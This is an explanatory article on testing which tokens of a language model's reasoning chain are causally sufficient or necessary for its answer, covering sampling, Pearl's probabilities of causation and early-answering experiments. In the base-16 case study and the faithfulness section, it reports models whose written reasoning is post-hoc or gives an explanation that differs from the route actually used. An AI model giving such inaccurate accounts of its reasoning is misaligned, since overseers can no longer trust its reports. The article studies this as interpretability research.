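# Causal sufficiency and necessity of tokens as explanations of a language model's answer

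## How a language model reaches an answer, and what can be changed along the way

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question by writing small pieces of text one after another, and many current models write out their working, called a reasoning chain, before the final answer. Causal sufficiency and causal necessity are two criteria for explaining such an answer by the text that came before it. Text is sufficient for an answer if the model almost always ends with that answer when it starts from that text. A piece of text is necessary if the model would probably have answered differently with something else in its place. Both ideas are much older than language models, and Judea Pearl formalized them as probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. Researchers can test them on a language model by editing the text, letting the model write the rest again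 and counting the answers.

### One token at a time

The unit in which a model reads and writes is the token, a word or part of a word. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically 50,000 to 200,000 according to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*. At every position the model takes in all the text so far and computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

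$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature, which the user of the model chooses. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case with a vocabulary of only four tokens, each standing for something a customer-service system might do next. The scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and only the temperature varies:

| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
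|---|---|---|---|
| look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| ask to clarify | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

A low temperature piles the probability onto the favourite and a high one spreads it out. The ranking never changes.

The program still has to pick one token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, cut into one piece per token, each as long as the probability the model gives that token. The token whose piece the dart hits comes next. At temperature 1 in the table, "look up order" has the longest piece, but more than a third of the darts land elsewhere. Each position has a new throw, independent of the earlier throws and of the text.

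The program then appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes a new set of probabilities from the longer text. The prefix at a given token is the prompt plus everything the model has written up to that token. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* that the model has no memory or internal state beyond this prefix. (Real systems store intermediate results to save time, but the same prefix would produce them again.) Each token is part of the input for every token that follows, so it can influence an answer that comes much later in the text.

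Aboulalaâ argues that a single implausible token derails everything the model writes after it. He supposes that the implausible tokens at each position have a combined probability of 3 percent, so a model writing 500 tokens is almost certain to pick at least one. This overstates the harm for models that check their own work, which often correct a mistake after writing it. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens from sampling.

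Since each token depends only on what precedes it, the probability of a whole text is a product. Write $q$ for the question, $r_1,\dots,r_n$ for the tokens of the reasoning chain and $a_1,\dots,a_m$ for those of the answer, with $r_{<t}$ meaning all chain tokens before the $t$-th. Then

$$P(r,a\mid q)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(r_t\mid q,r_{<t})\;\times\;\prod_{j=1}^{m}P(a_j\mid q,r,a_{<j}).$$

This is the probability of one exact chain followed by one exact answer, and it is nearly always minute. If 200 tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the chance of getting all 200 is below one in a billion. A researcher usually cares about the answer whatever the route to it, and that means adding up over all possible chains:

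$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_{r}P(r\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,r).$$

This sum has too many terms to compute. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ possible continuations of just 20 tokens. Researchers can instead estimate the sum by sampling rollouts. A rollout is one complete continuation sampled from the model, starting at a chosen prefix. If 63 of 100 rollouts from a prefix end in a certain answer, the estimated probability of that answer given that prefix is 0.63.

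### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding avoids the randomness of sampling by always taking the most probable next token, so the same prefix should lead to the same text every time. An experimenter can then change one token, run the model once, and attribute any difference in the answer to that change. But a greedy run follows a single path, so it gives a yes or a no instead of the probability that sampling would give.

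In practice, greedy runs of the same prompt do not always produce the same text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes 1,000 greedy runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on a large Qwen model, which produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and 8 continuing "New York City". The texts differed because the server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the machine adds numbers. A different order gives slightly different rounding, which can change which token ranks first when two are almost tied. Once the engineers made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

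Reasoning models seem especially sensitive to small numerical differences because their two most probable tokens are often nearly tied, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). When one 7-billion-parameter model decoded greedily in a common 16-bit number format, its accuracy on competition mathematics varied across hardware settings with a standard deviation of up to 9 percent. The variation almost vanished in 32-bit arithmetic. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model's greedy output changed at the 58th token when the same prompt ran in a batch of eight. The output matched the original in the other batches tried, so the example shows that such changes still happen but not how often. In a causal test, the experimenter should therefore rerun the unedited text under the same conditions and check that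 it still gives the old answer before attributing a changed answer to an edit.

### Had the answer settled, and did this token matter?

A reader examining a token in a reasoning chain may want to know whether the model's answer was already fixed at that point, or whether a different token there would have changed the answer.

Prefix sufficiency is the probability that the model gives the answer under study once the text up to and including a given token is fixed. It is a property of the whole prefix, even if we loosely call its last token the point where the answer became settled. Token necessity is a property of a single position. It is how far that probability falls when a different token is put in that position, the text before it is kept the same, and the model generates the rest again.

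Prefix sufficiency can be high when token necessity is low, and vice versa. Take the question "Is 91 prime?" and this invented chain: "Not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Try 7. 7 × 13 = 91, so 91 is not prime. Its digits add up to 10." The answer under study is "no". Once the model has written the closing "10", hardly any rollouts will end in "yes", so prefix sufficiency is close to 1. But replacing "10" with "11" still leaves the answer as "no", so the necessity of that token is about zero.

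Suppose that 60 of 100 rollouts starting right after the word "Try" end in "no", while in the other 40 the model tests 11 instead of 7 or makes a mistake in the division. Suppose also that with "So" in place of "Try", the model mostly continues "So 91 is prime", and only 10 of 100 rollouts end in "no". Choosing "Try" over "So" then makes "no" more likely by 50 percentage points, which is a large effect for one token, but still leaves the answer far from settled.

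### Setting a token is different from observing it

Most attempts to find causes have to rely on records of what happened. Suppose a researcher collects thousands of reasoning chains and finds that those containing the word "Wait" end in wrong answers more often than the rest. This would not show that "Wait" causes errors, because hard questions could produce both the word and the errors. "Wait" might even prevent some errors.

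A researcher who can run a language model from a chosen prefix can test directly how a token affects the answer. She adds "Wait" to the prefix and samples a hundred rollouts, then goes back to the same prefix, adds a different token and samples a hundred more. The question and all the earlier text are identical in the two groups, so apart from sampling noise, any difference in the answers comes from the token and from what the model went on to write because of it. Setting part of the text to a chosen value and observing what follows is called an intervention, usually written with Pearl's $do(\dots)$ notation. The researcher can return to the same prefix as often as her budget allows, whereas a doctor cannot give the same patient, in the same condition, first the drug and then the placebo. She can also cut the text short at that point, swap a token, or add an instruction to answer immediately.

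The difference between observing and setting depends on how much of the text is held fixed. Let $s$ be the complete text before some position, $x$ the token at that position and $w$ one particular value for it. If the model itself could have written $w$ there, then

$$P(a\mid s,\,x=w)=P(a\mid s,\,do(x=w)).$$

Given $s$, only a random draw determines whether the model writes $w$, and that draw is independent of the later draws. Rollouts in which the model happened to write $w$ therefore have the same distribution of answers as rollouts in which the experimenter inserted it. This equality fails when the researcher pools chains with different prefixes, as in the "Wait" example, because the prefix then influences both the token and the answer. If the model would never write $w$ after $s$, there are no natural rollouts with $w$ to observe. The experimenter can still force the token in, but the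 model then continues a text it would not have produced.

A single rerun is weak evidence that an edit changed a model's answer, because the sampler draws new random numbers each time. In an illustration by Chatzi and colleagues, a model says that its favourite colour is blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. When "blue" is changed to "purple" and the model is run from there, it thanks the user and asks for their favourite colour. But a rerun with "blue" left in place also drops the sea and thanks the user, so the edit may not have caused the new ending. Comparing many reruns with and without the edit averages out the randomness and shows what the edit tends to do. Ordinary reruns don't show whether the original run would have ended differently with the same random numbers, which is a counterfactual question.

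### The base-16 problem

A small problem illustrates these tests: how many binary digits does the base-16 number 66666 have? Each base-16 digit stands for a value from 0 to 15, which takes four binary digits, or bits, to write, so five digits give 20 bits. The first 6 is written 0110, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) use the problem as the case study in *Thought Anchors*, a paper on which steps of a reasoning chain matter. Each step is one sentence. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, at a temperature of 0.6, and picked problems that the model solves between 25 and 75 percent of the time. The model therefore gives both right and wrong answers often enough that the text can make either more likely.

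The chain starts towards the wrong answer but ends in the correct one. Counting sentences from zero, the model reaches "5×4=20 bits" in sentence 8 and repeats the figure in sentence 11. In sentence 12 it raises the possibility that a leading zero might affect the count. In sentence 13 it proposes converting the number to decimal and checking how many bits that takes. Sentence 13 had the largest measured influence on the answer of any sentence in the chain. The conversion gives 419,430, which lies between $2^{18}=262{,}144$ and $2^{19}=524{,}288$, so the number needs 19 bits, as the model concludes in sentence 41. The model points out the conflict with its earlier 20, repeats the arithmetic, and only in sentence 66 suggests that leading zeros do not count.

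So there are at least two ways to reach 19, one using the leading zero and one using the decimal value. The model's output hints at the first, uses the second to get the answer, and then gives the first as the explanation.

### Which answer is the target?

Every test of sufficiency or necessity needs a target answer, which is the answer the test is meant to explain. The target may be the answer the model gave or the correct one. In the chain just described, both are 19, so the choice makes no difference. But if a run ends in 20, a test with 20 as the target examines why the model gave that answer, while a test with 19 examines what helped or hindered the model in getting the problem right.

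These are separate questions unless 19 and 20 are the only possible answers, because a word can make 20 more likely without making 19 less likely. In sentence 7 the model counts "five digits in total". Suppose that with "five", 70 rollouts in 100 end in 20 and 30 end in 19, and that with "six" instead, 65 end in 24, 5 in 20 and 30 in 19. The word "five" is then highly necessary for the model's own answer of 20, whose probability falls by 65 percentage points when the word is replaced, but it has no effect on the probability of the correct answer, 19.

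Most published tests take the correct answer as their target, often without saying so. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) looks for the fewest opening steps after which a model answers correctly if made to stop there, and tests only chains that originally led to a correct answer. *Broken Chains* (2026) cuts reasoning short and measures accuracy. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) defines a chain's importance as the accuracy a model loses when other text replaces it, and *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) removes steps while trying to keep answers accurate. This target is sensible for making models cheaper or better, but poor for finding out why a model went wrong, because an accuracy score treats 20, 24 and every other wrong answer the same.

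Some researchers track all the answers at once. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) follows the distribution of outcomes through a text and looks for forking tokens, which would lead to a very different outcome if replaced. Bogdan and colleagues also compute their main scores from distributions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of final answers, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They plot accuracy alongside because it is easier to read. The divergence would detect the switch from "five" to "six", but it gives only the size of the change. To learn whether the answers moved towards 20 or away from it, one still has to choose a target answer and count how often it appears.

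## Probability of necessity and probability of sufficiency

Pearl's probabilities of causation apply when a cause is present or absent and an effect occurs or does not. A language model's answer can be treated as such an effect once a researcher has chosen a target answer, because every run either produces that answer or doesn't. Pearl defined these probabilities in *Probabilities of causation* (1999) with lawsuits and epidemiology in mind, where the question might be whether a drug killed a particular patient. Tian and Pearl (2000), in a second paper called *Probabilities of causation*, worked out how much can be learned about them from data.

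### Definitions

Let $x$ mean that a token is present and $x'$ that it is absent, which for a language model means that some chosen replacement stands in its position. Let $y$ be the target answer and $y'$ any other answer. The subscript in $y_x$ marks an intervention: $y_x$ means that the run would end in the target answer if the experimenter set the token to $x$, whichever token the run really contained. Likewise, $y'_{x'}$ means that the run would miss the target answer with the replacement in place. The three probabilities are

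$$\mathrm{PN}=P(y'_{x'}\mid x,y),\qquad \mathrm{PS}=P(y_x\mid x',y'),\qquad \mathrm{PNS}=P(y_x,\,y'_{x'}).$$

Among runs that contained the token and ended in the target answer, the probability of necessity (PN) is the share that would have ended differently with the replacement. Among runs that contained the replacement and did not reach the target answer, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share that would have reached it with the token. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of all runs that would reach the target answer with the token but not with the replacement.

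"Would have" refers here to the same run with everything else unchanged. Pearl assumes that a set of background conditions $u$ determines the outcome both with the cause and without it, so we need probabilities only because we don't know $u$. For a language model, $u$ is the series of random draws that pick the tokens.

Pearl illustrates the definitions with a bet on a fair coin. If a player bets on heads and wins, the coin came up heads, so a bet on tails would have lost and PN is 1. If a player bets on tails and loses, the coin also came up heads, so a bet on heads would have won and PS is 1. PNS is only ½ because a bet on heads loses on half of all tosses. Yet the chance of winning is ½ for either bet, so an experiment comparing the two would find no effect. If a bookmaker ignored the bet and paid out whenever the coin came up heads, the frequencies would be the same, but all three probabilities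 would be zero.

### Bounds from an experiment

PNS depends on both outcomes for the same run, which ordinary rollouts cannot show, but their frequencies put bounds on PNS.

Take a token with which the model reaches the correct answer with probability 0.9, and without which it does so with probability 0.3. The correct answer is the target. Every run then belongs to one of four kinds, according to how it would end in each case:

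| With the token | Without it | Share of runs | Lowest PNS | Highest PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | $a$ | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| correct | wrong | $b$ | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| wrong | correct | $c$ | 0 | 0.1 |
| wrong | wrong | $d$ | 0.1 | 0 |

PNS is $b$. The experiment fixes two sums, $a+b=0.9$ and $a+c=0.3$, and subtracting the second from the first gives $b=0.6+c$. Since $c$ cannot be negative, PNS is at least 0.6. The runs that go wrong without the token make up $b+d=0.7$ of the total, so PNS is at most 0.7. The last two columns give shares that match the experiment and reach these limits.

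The general rule follows from a fact about any two events. The probability that both happen cannot exceed the smaller of their probabilities, and it cannot fall below their sum minus one. Applying this to $y_x$ and $y'_{x'}$ gives

$$\max[0,\;P(y_x)-P(y_{x'})]\;\le\;\mathrm{PNS}\;\le\;\min[P(y_x),\;P(y'_{x'})].$$

Narrowing this range requires further assumptions or other kinds of data. In the coin example, the range runs from 0, if the bookmaker ignores the bet, to ½, if the game is honest. More rollouts would make the two measured probabilities more precise but would not shrink the range.

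### Exogeneity and monotonicity

Tian and Pearl show that experimental data alone put no limits on PN or PS, because both are conditional on which token a run contained naturally, and the experimenter overrides that token. Exogeneity connects the experimental results to these natural runs. A cause is exogenous if the way a case would respond to its presence or absence is independent of whether the cause was actually present. In symbols, $P(y_x)=P(y\mid x)$ and $P(y_{x'})=P(y\mid x')$. Epidemiologists call this "no confounding".

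Runs from a single fixed prefix satisfy this condition, so those that contain the token are a fair sample of the four kinds in the table, and so are those that contain the replacement. Among runs with the token that end correctly, the share that needed it is $b/(a+b)$. Among runs with the replacement that end wrongly, the share that the token would have rescued is $b/(b+d)$. Hence

$$\mathrm{PN}=\frac{\mathrm{PNS}}{P(y\mid x)},\qquad \mathrm{PS}=\frac{\mathrm{PNS}}{P(y'\mid x')}.$$

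In the example, PN lies between 0.67 and 0.78, and PS between 0.86 and 1.

Monotonicity is the assumption that the cause never prevents the effect. Here, it means that no run would go from correct to wrong if the token took the place of the replacement, so $c=0$. PNS is then exactly $0.9-0.3=0.6$. If exogeneity also holds, PN is $0.6/0.9=0.67$ and PS is $0.6/0.7=0.86$. If monotonicity fails, these three values are still lower bounds.

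Monotonicity is implausible for a language model. Replacing a token changes the probabilities of everything that comes later, so a random draw that would have selected a sound step may select a mistake instead. A token that raises accuracy from 0.3 to 0.9 can still make a few runs fail that would have succeeded without it. Tian and Pearl offer a partial test, which checks whether the overall frequency of the effect lies between $P(y_{x'})$ and $P(y_x)$, as monotonicity requires. But for runs from one prefix, the overall frequency is an average of those two numbers, so any token that raises accuracy on average passes the test. A researcher who has only rollouts should therefore report the range, 0.6 to 0.7, instead of the single value.

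PN and PS also respond differently to accidents and lucky guesses. If monotonicity still holds and a formatting error unrelated to the token spoils half of all answers, the two success rates drop to 0.45 and 0.15. PN stays at 0.67, because it counts only runs that escaped the error, but PS falls to 0.35. If there is instead no formatting error and every failing run gets an even chance of a lucky guess, also unrelated to the token, the rates become 0.95 and 0.65. PS then stays at 0.86, because it counts only runs where the guess failed, while PN falls to 0.32. Pearl proves both results in general. They matter for multiple-choice questions, where a model can often guess correctly and a low PN may reflect the guessing more than the token.

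### When the cause is not exogenous

Exogeneity fails when researchers pool runs from different prefixes, as in the "Wait" example. Tian and Pearl show that experimental results and ordinary records can then reveal more together than either does alone. Their combined lower bounds are

$$\mathrm{PN}\ge\frac{P(y)-P(y_{x'})}{P(x,y)},\qquad \mathrm{PS}\ge\frac{P(y_x)-P(y)}{P(x',y')},$$

and under monotonicity both hold as equalities.

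Their example is an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomized trial, 16 of 1,000 patients who receive the drug die, against 14 of 1,000 who do not. If the patients who choose the drug were like everyone else, this would put PN at only 0.125 under monotonicity. But records of patients who made their own choice show 2 deaths among 1,000 users and 28 among 1,000 non-users. The first formula then gives

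$$\frac{0.015-0.014}{0.001}=1.$$

The trial implies that 1.4 percent of all patients would die if nobody took the drug. In the records, 28 of 2,000 patients avoided the drug and died, which accounts for the full 1.4 percent. So none of the users would have died without the drug, and it killed every user who died. The figures are contrived, but a court that saw only the trial would have reached the opposite verdict.

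### PS is not the sufficiency of a prefix

Prefix sufficiency, the everyday sense of sufficiency, is $P(y_x)$ computed with the earlier text held fixed. It can differ widely from PS under monotonicity, although the two happen to be close in the worked example, at 0.9 and 0.86. If the model is correct with probability 0.99 with the token and 0.98 without it, prefix sufficiency is 0.99, but PS under monotonicity is only $0.01/0.02=0.5$. If both probabilities are 0.99, prefix sufficiency is still 0.99 because the earlier text already makes a correct answer very likely, but PS is zero because adding the token would correct none of the runs that fail without it.

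The two can also differ in the other direction. Betting on heads has a PS of 1, even though it wins only half the time.

Pearl wanted PS to measure the capacity of a cause to produce an effect. A cause can only produce an effect that is not already present, so he defined PS over cases in which cause and effect were both absent. PS gives a reason to blame a fire on the match rather than on the oxygen in the room. Both are necessary for the fire, so both have a PN of 1, but the match has a higher PS. In a room without a fire, striking a match would start one whenever oxygen is present, which is nearly always, whereas adding oxygen would start one only if someone were striking a match.

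The gap between PS and prefix sufficiency depends on assuming that the real and imagined runs share the same random draws. If the randomness after the token is irreducible, a failure with the replacement gives no information about how the run would have gone with the token. For that case, Watson and Beckers (2026) show in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* that PS is $P(y\mid x)$ and PN is $P(y'\mid x')$, which here are 0.9 and 0.7.

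PS is undefined when cause and effect are never absent together, which happens easily with language models. In the chain about whether 91 is prime, replacing the closing "10" with "11" leaves the answer at "no". If this holds in every run, the replacement never leads to another answer and the definition of PS divides by zero, while prefix sufficiency is 1. Greedy decoding creates a different obstacle, because runs with the replacement never occur naturally. An experimenter can produce such runs by assigning the token with a coin flip, but PS remains undefined if the answer never changes.

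### Overdetermination and pre-emption

Pearl compares PN and PS using an example in which two marksmen, A and B, shoot a prisoner if a court orders his execution, which it does with probability ½. Both men are perfect shots and obey orders. Consider A's shot as the cause of death. If the prisoner is dead, the court gave the order and B fired too, so the prisoner would have died without A's shot, and PN is 0. If the prisoner is alive, there was no order and neither man fired, but a shot from A would have killed him, so PS is 1. PNS is ½, the probability that the court gives no order.

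The same values hold for B. Judged by necessity alone, neither marksman caused the death. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where several causes occur together and each would have been enough. A test that replaces one token at a time can fail in the same way. If a reasoning chain derives the answer 19 twice, the model may still answer 19 after the experimenter removes either derivation alone.

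The high PS shows that either shot could kill the prisoner. An older account, proposed by the philosopher J. L. Mackie in 1965, also handles the case. It holds that what we call a cause is usually an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. A's shot is insufficient alone because the rifle must also be loaded and the line of fire clear. The shot and these other conditions are sufficient together, but the others are not sufficient without the shot. The whole set is unnecessary because B's shot would also have killed the prisoner. A's shot is therefore an INUS condition of the death, and so is B's.

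Now let B be a backup who fires only if A does not. A fires and kills the prisoner, so B does not fire. This is pre-emption, in which one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. The PN of A's shot is again 0, although this time it is clear that A killed the prisoner.

PS does not always settle such cases. In a story that Pearl takes from the philosopher Patrick Suppes, a desert traveller has two enemies. One poisons his canteen. The other shoots the canteen and empties it before the traveller drinks, and the traveller dies of thirst. Leaving aside any chance of rescue, the poison and the shot both have a PN of 0 and a PS of 1, although the poison never reached him. The INUS test fails too, because poison in a traveller's only canteen is enough for his death whether or not somebody drains it. PN and PS depend only on how the outcome responds to the causes, but the poison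 and the shot differ in the steps between cause and outcome.

Halpern and Pearl's account of actual causation, the causation of one particular event, uses those steps. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes its central device, which is to vary the candidate cause while holding certain other facts as they really were. In the desert example, the traveller swallowed no poison. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the shot, he survives, so the shot was a cause. If we remove the poison instead, the canteen is still empty and he still dies. In the backup marksman example, the fact to hold fixed is that B did not fire.

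When both marksmen fire, holding the other facts fixed does not identify A's shot as a cause, because B's shot is one of those facts. An early version of the test, which Pearl describes for two switches wired to one lamp, allows a small change to the situation: it disconnects one switch and checks whether the lamp depends on the other. Removing B's shot in the same way makes A's shot a cause, and removing A's shot makes B's shot a cause.

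The account has not ended the dispute over what counts as a cause. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, calls the Halpern–Pearl definitions by far the most influential, but notes several revisions and dozens of papers trying to improve on Pearl's original. What counts as a cause can also depend on the choice of variables in the causal model, so Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that judgments of actual causation are subjective.

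For a reasoning chain, the device would mean holding parts of the later text fixed. In the base-16 problem, suppose the model converts the number to decimal and gets 19, but without the conversion it would always have noticed the leading zero and reached 19 that way. Replacing the conversion and letting the model write the rest leaves the answer unchanged, so the conversion seems unnecessary. If the experimenter also keeps the leading-zero argument out of the new text, because it was absent from the original chain, the model answers 20 and the conversion counts as a cause. It is hard to know what to hold fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues point out that the number of possible sets of facts grows exponentially, which rules out an exhaustive search over a chain of several hundred tokens.

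### González and Nori's test of language models

Researchers had already applied PN, PS and PNS to text by 2023, when *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (2023) used them to choose rationales, the parts of an input that explain a classifier's label. González and Nori, in *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024), brought PN and PS to generative language models. They varied a condition stated in the question and left the model's own text alone. (*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* later applied PNS to individual reasoning steps.)

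In their main example, the cause is that a number is divisible by 3, and the effect is that it is divisible by 6. For each whole number from 1 to 400, they asked the model whether 6 divides it. They then asked the model to imagine that the number did, or did not, have 3 as a prime factor, with its other prime factors unchanged, and to answer again. They collected ten answers to each prompt and used them to compute PN and PS with the two monotonicity formulas given above for causes that are not exogenous.

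The true PN is 1 because a number divisible by 6 would stop being divisible by 6 if it lost its factor of 3. The true PS is 0.5 because half of the numbers not divisible by 3 are even, and only those would become divisible by 6 if they gained a factor of 3. A model passed if the spread of its estimates, over 500 random resamplings of its answers, overlapped with these true values.

González and Nori tested GPT-2, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on this problem and three others: whether the sum of three integers is even, whether a division of sweets satisfies everyone at a party, and whether two comparisons settle the order of three numbers. Only GPT-4 passed, and only on divisibility by 6, with a PN of 0.984 and a PS of 0.505. GPT-3.5-turbo answered almost all the direct divisibility questions correctly but got more than a quarter of the hypothetical ones wrong. These models are several generations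 old, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

The estimates are very sensitive to mistakes in the hypothetical answers. When González and Nori took the correct answers and changed 5 percent of them at random, the estimated PN fell from 1 to between 0.5 and 0.9. The drop is large because PN is calculated by dividing by $P(x,y)$, which is only about 0.17, since about one number in six is divisible by 6. If 5 percent of the answers for numbers without a factor of 3 wrongly become "yes", $P(y_{x'})$ rises from 0 to 0.05, and PN drops to about $(0.17-0.05)/0.17=0.7$. With 20 percent of the answers changed, the estimate was negative, which is impossible for a probability.

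A more serious fault is that the even-sum problem violates the monotonicity assumption behind the formulas. Making the first integer even can make the sum even or odd, depending on the other two. As in the coin bet, changing the first integer from even to odd always changes the result, so PN and PS are both 1 by definition. But half of all sums are even whatever the first integer is, so the formulas give 0 for both. González and Nori report that GPT-2 had an accurate PN on this problem, but a model that answered "yes" to every question would also get a PN of 0 from the formula.

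*Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (2024) raises another objection, that averages can be correct when the individual answers are wrong. In the divisibility problem, a model could answer that gaining a factor of 3 makes odd numbers divisible by 6 but not even ones. It would be wrong about every number that lacked the factor, but its PS would still be the correct 0.5. The paper therefore checks necessity and sufficiency case by case and reports how often the model gets them wrong.

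## Testing sufficiency by cutting the text and forcing an answer

A direct way to test whether a prefix is sufficient is to cut the reasoning off after it and make the model answer. The experimenter takes a finished reasoning chain and keeps only its first $k$ steps or tokens. She then adds the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by an opening such as "The final answer is", and lets the model write a few more tokens, which are the forced answer. She repeats this for every $k$ from zero to the full length $N$.

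In the earlier chain about whether 91 is prime, each of the four sentences is one step and the target answer is "no". If the forced answers after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps are yes, yes, yes, no and no, then the first three steps are sufficient for the target and the first two are not. This fits the text, since the third step contains the factorization.

Cutting the reasoning short is itself an intervention, so the forced answer depends on both the prefix and the interruption. Letting the model continue reasoning from the same prefix can give a different result.

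### Early answering

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this test as "early answering" in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They wanted to detect post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its conclusion is settled. Using a 175-billion-parameter model, they sampled 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice datasets. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards. The researchers cut each chain before the first sentence and after every sentence, and asked the model for the most likely answer at each cut. They compared these answers with the model's answer after the complete chain, whether or not that answer was correct.

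They plotted the share of forced answers that matched the final one against the fraction of the chain kept, and measured the area above the curve. This area is 0 if every forced answer matches, and is larger when the answers start matching only late in the chain. It was 0.44 for AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but only 0.02 for the easier of two sets of school science questions. Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 percent of the time on AQuA and less than 10 percent on those science questions.

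The area was only weakly related to how much reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the area was the second largest of the eight. This is possible because the test used the model's own answer as the target, whether or not it was correct. A chain can turn some wrong answers into right ones and about as many right answers into wrong ones, leaving accuracy almost unchanged.

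### The critical prefix and the redundancy ratio

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* reduces the series of forced answers to one number. Write $f(k)$ for the forced answer after $k$ steps and $a^*$ for the correct answer. The critical prefix is the shortest one that gives the correct answer, and the redundancy ratio is the share of the chain that comes after it:

$$k^*=\min\{k\in\{1,\dots,N\}:f(k)=a^*\},\qquad \rho=1-\frac{k^*}{N}.$$

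In the example of 91, $k^*$ is 3 and $\rho$ is ¼.

The paper applies this to four reasoning models on 60 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Each model wrote three chains per problem, and the results cover the 1,880 of the 2,520 chains that ended in the correct answer. A step is a paragraph or part of one, and words such as "Wait" or "Therefore" start a new step. The models generated the forced answers by greedy decoding, with a limit of 64 tokens.

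| Model | Benchmark | Average steps | Median critical prefix | Redundancy, model's own answers | Redundancy, outside reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 12.0 | 1 | 77.8% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 21.3 | 2 | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 23.0 | 1 | 92.5% | 59.7% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 46.1 | 1 | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | GSM8K | 5.5 | 1 | 67.5% | 34.1% |
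| R1-Distill-7B | MATH-500 | 32.4 | 5 | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | GSM8K | 16.4 | 1 | 90.6% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | MATH-500 | 61.6 | 1 | 90.9% | 31.0% |

Redundancy ranged from 61 to 93 percent. In six of the eight rows, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the chains. One DeepSeek-R1 chain about the domain of $\log x^2$ ran to 86 steps, although the first step established that $x$ can be anything except zero. In contrast, a 45-step chain about converting a number between bases led to the correct forced answer only when complete. Harder problems needed longer prefixes. For DeepSeek-R1, the average critical prefix rose from 1.6 steps at the easiest level of MATH-500 to 19 at the hardest, where redundancy was still 59 percent.

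The ratio also depends on how many steps a chain has. Since $k^*$ is at least 1, the maximum ratio is 80 percent for a chain of five steps and 98 percent for a chain of 50. The median critical prefix on GSM8K is one step for both the small distilled model and QwQ-32B, so the small model's redundancy is lower partly because its chains have fewer steps. The rule for dividing the text into steps could also affect the ratio. The paper tests this by changing the minimum step length for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, and the estimates stay between 75.7 and 76.3 percent. The paper says they are within 0.3 points of the main result, but the main result is 69.0 percent.

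According to the paper, models write much more than they need because their training rewards only a correct final answer. The paper proves that no policy with a finite average length is optimal under such a reward, because one more attempt can always raise the chance of success. The proof assumes that extra steps never undo earlier progress, but in real chains they sometimes do.

### When another model reads the prefix

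The last column of the table comes from giving the same prefixes to an outside model, GPT-4o mini. Redundancy falls in every row, by 9 to 60 percentage points, with the largest drop for Qwen3 on MATH-500. The paper's explanation is that Qwen3 is good at extracting answers from text in its own style.

There are two other possible explanations. GPT-4o mini may be worse at mathematics and need more of the working written out. It was also told to base its answer only on the reasoning provided, while the reasoning models were not. If Qwen3 can solve a problem from the question alone, its forced answer will be correct after almost any first step, even an empty one. A model that relies on the supplied text won't answer correctly until that text contains something useful.

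Qwen3's own column is the relevant one for explaining why Qwen3 gave an answer, because a prefix can be sufficient for one model but not for another. The outside reader's column gives a better idea of how much of the solution is in the text.

### What if the prompt is already enough?

The definition of $k^*$ starts at one step, and *How Much Thinking is Enough?* gives no results for an empty chain, which leaves a large gap in the argument. Suppose that, for 100 chains that ended correctly, forcing an answer would give the correct one in 60 cases with no reasoning and in 65 after the first step. The median critical prefix would then be one step, even though the first step made a difference to only about five chains. Selecting chains that ended correctly makes this more likely, because it favours problems that are easy for the model.

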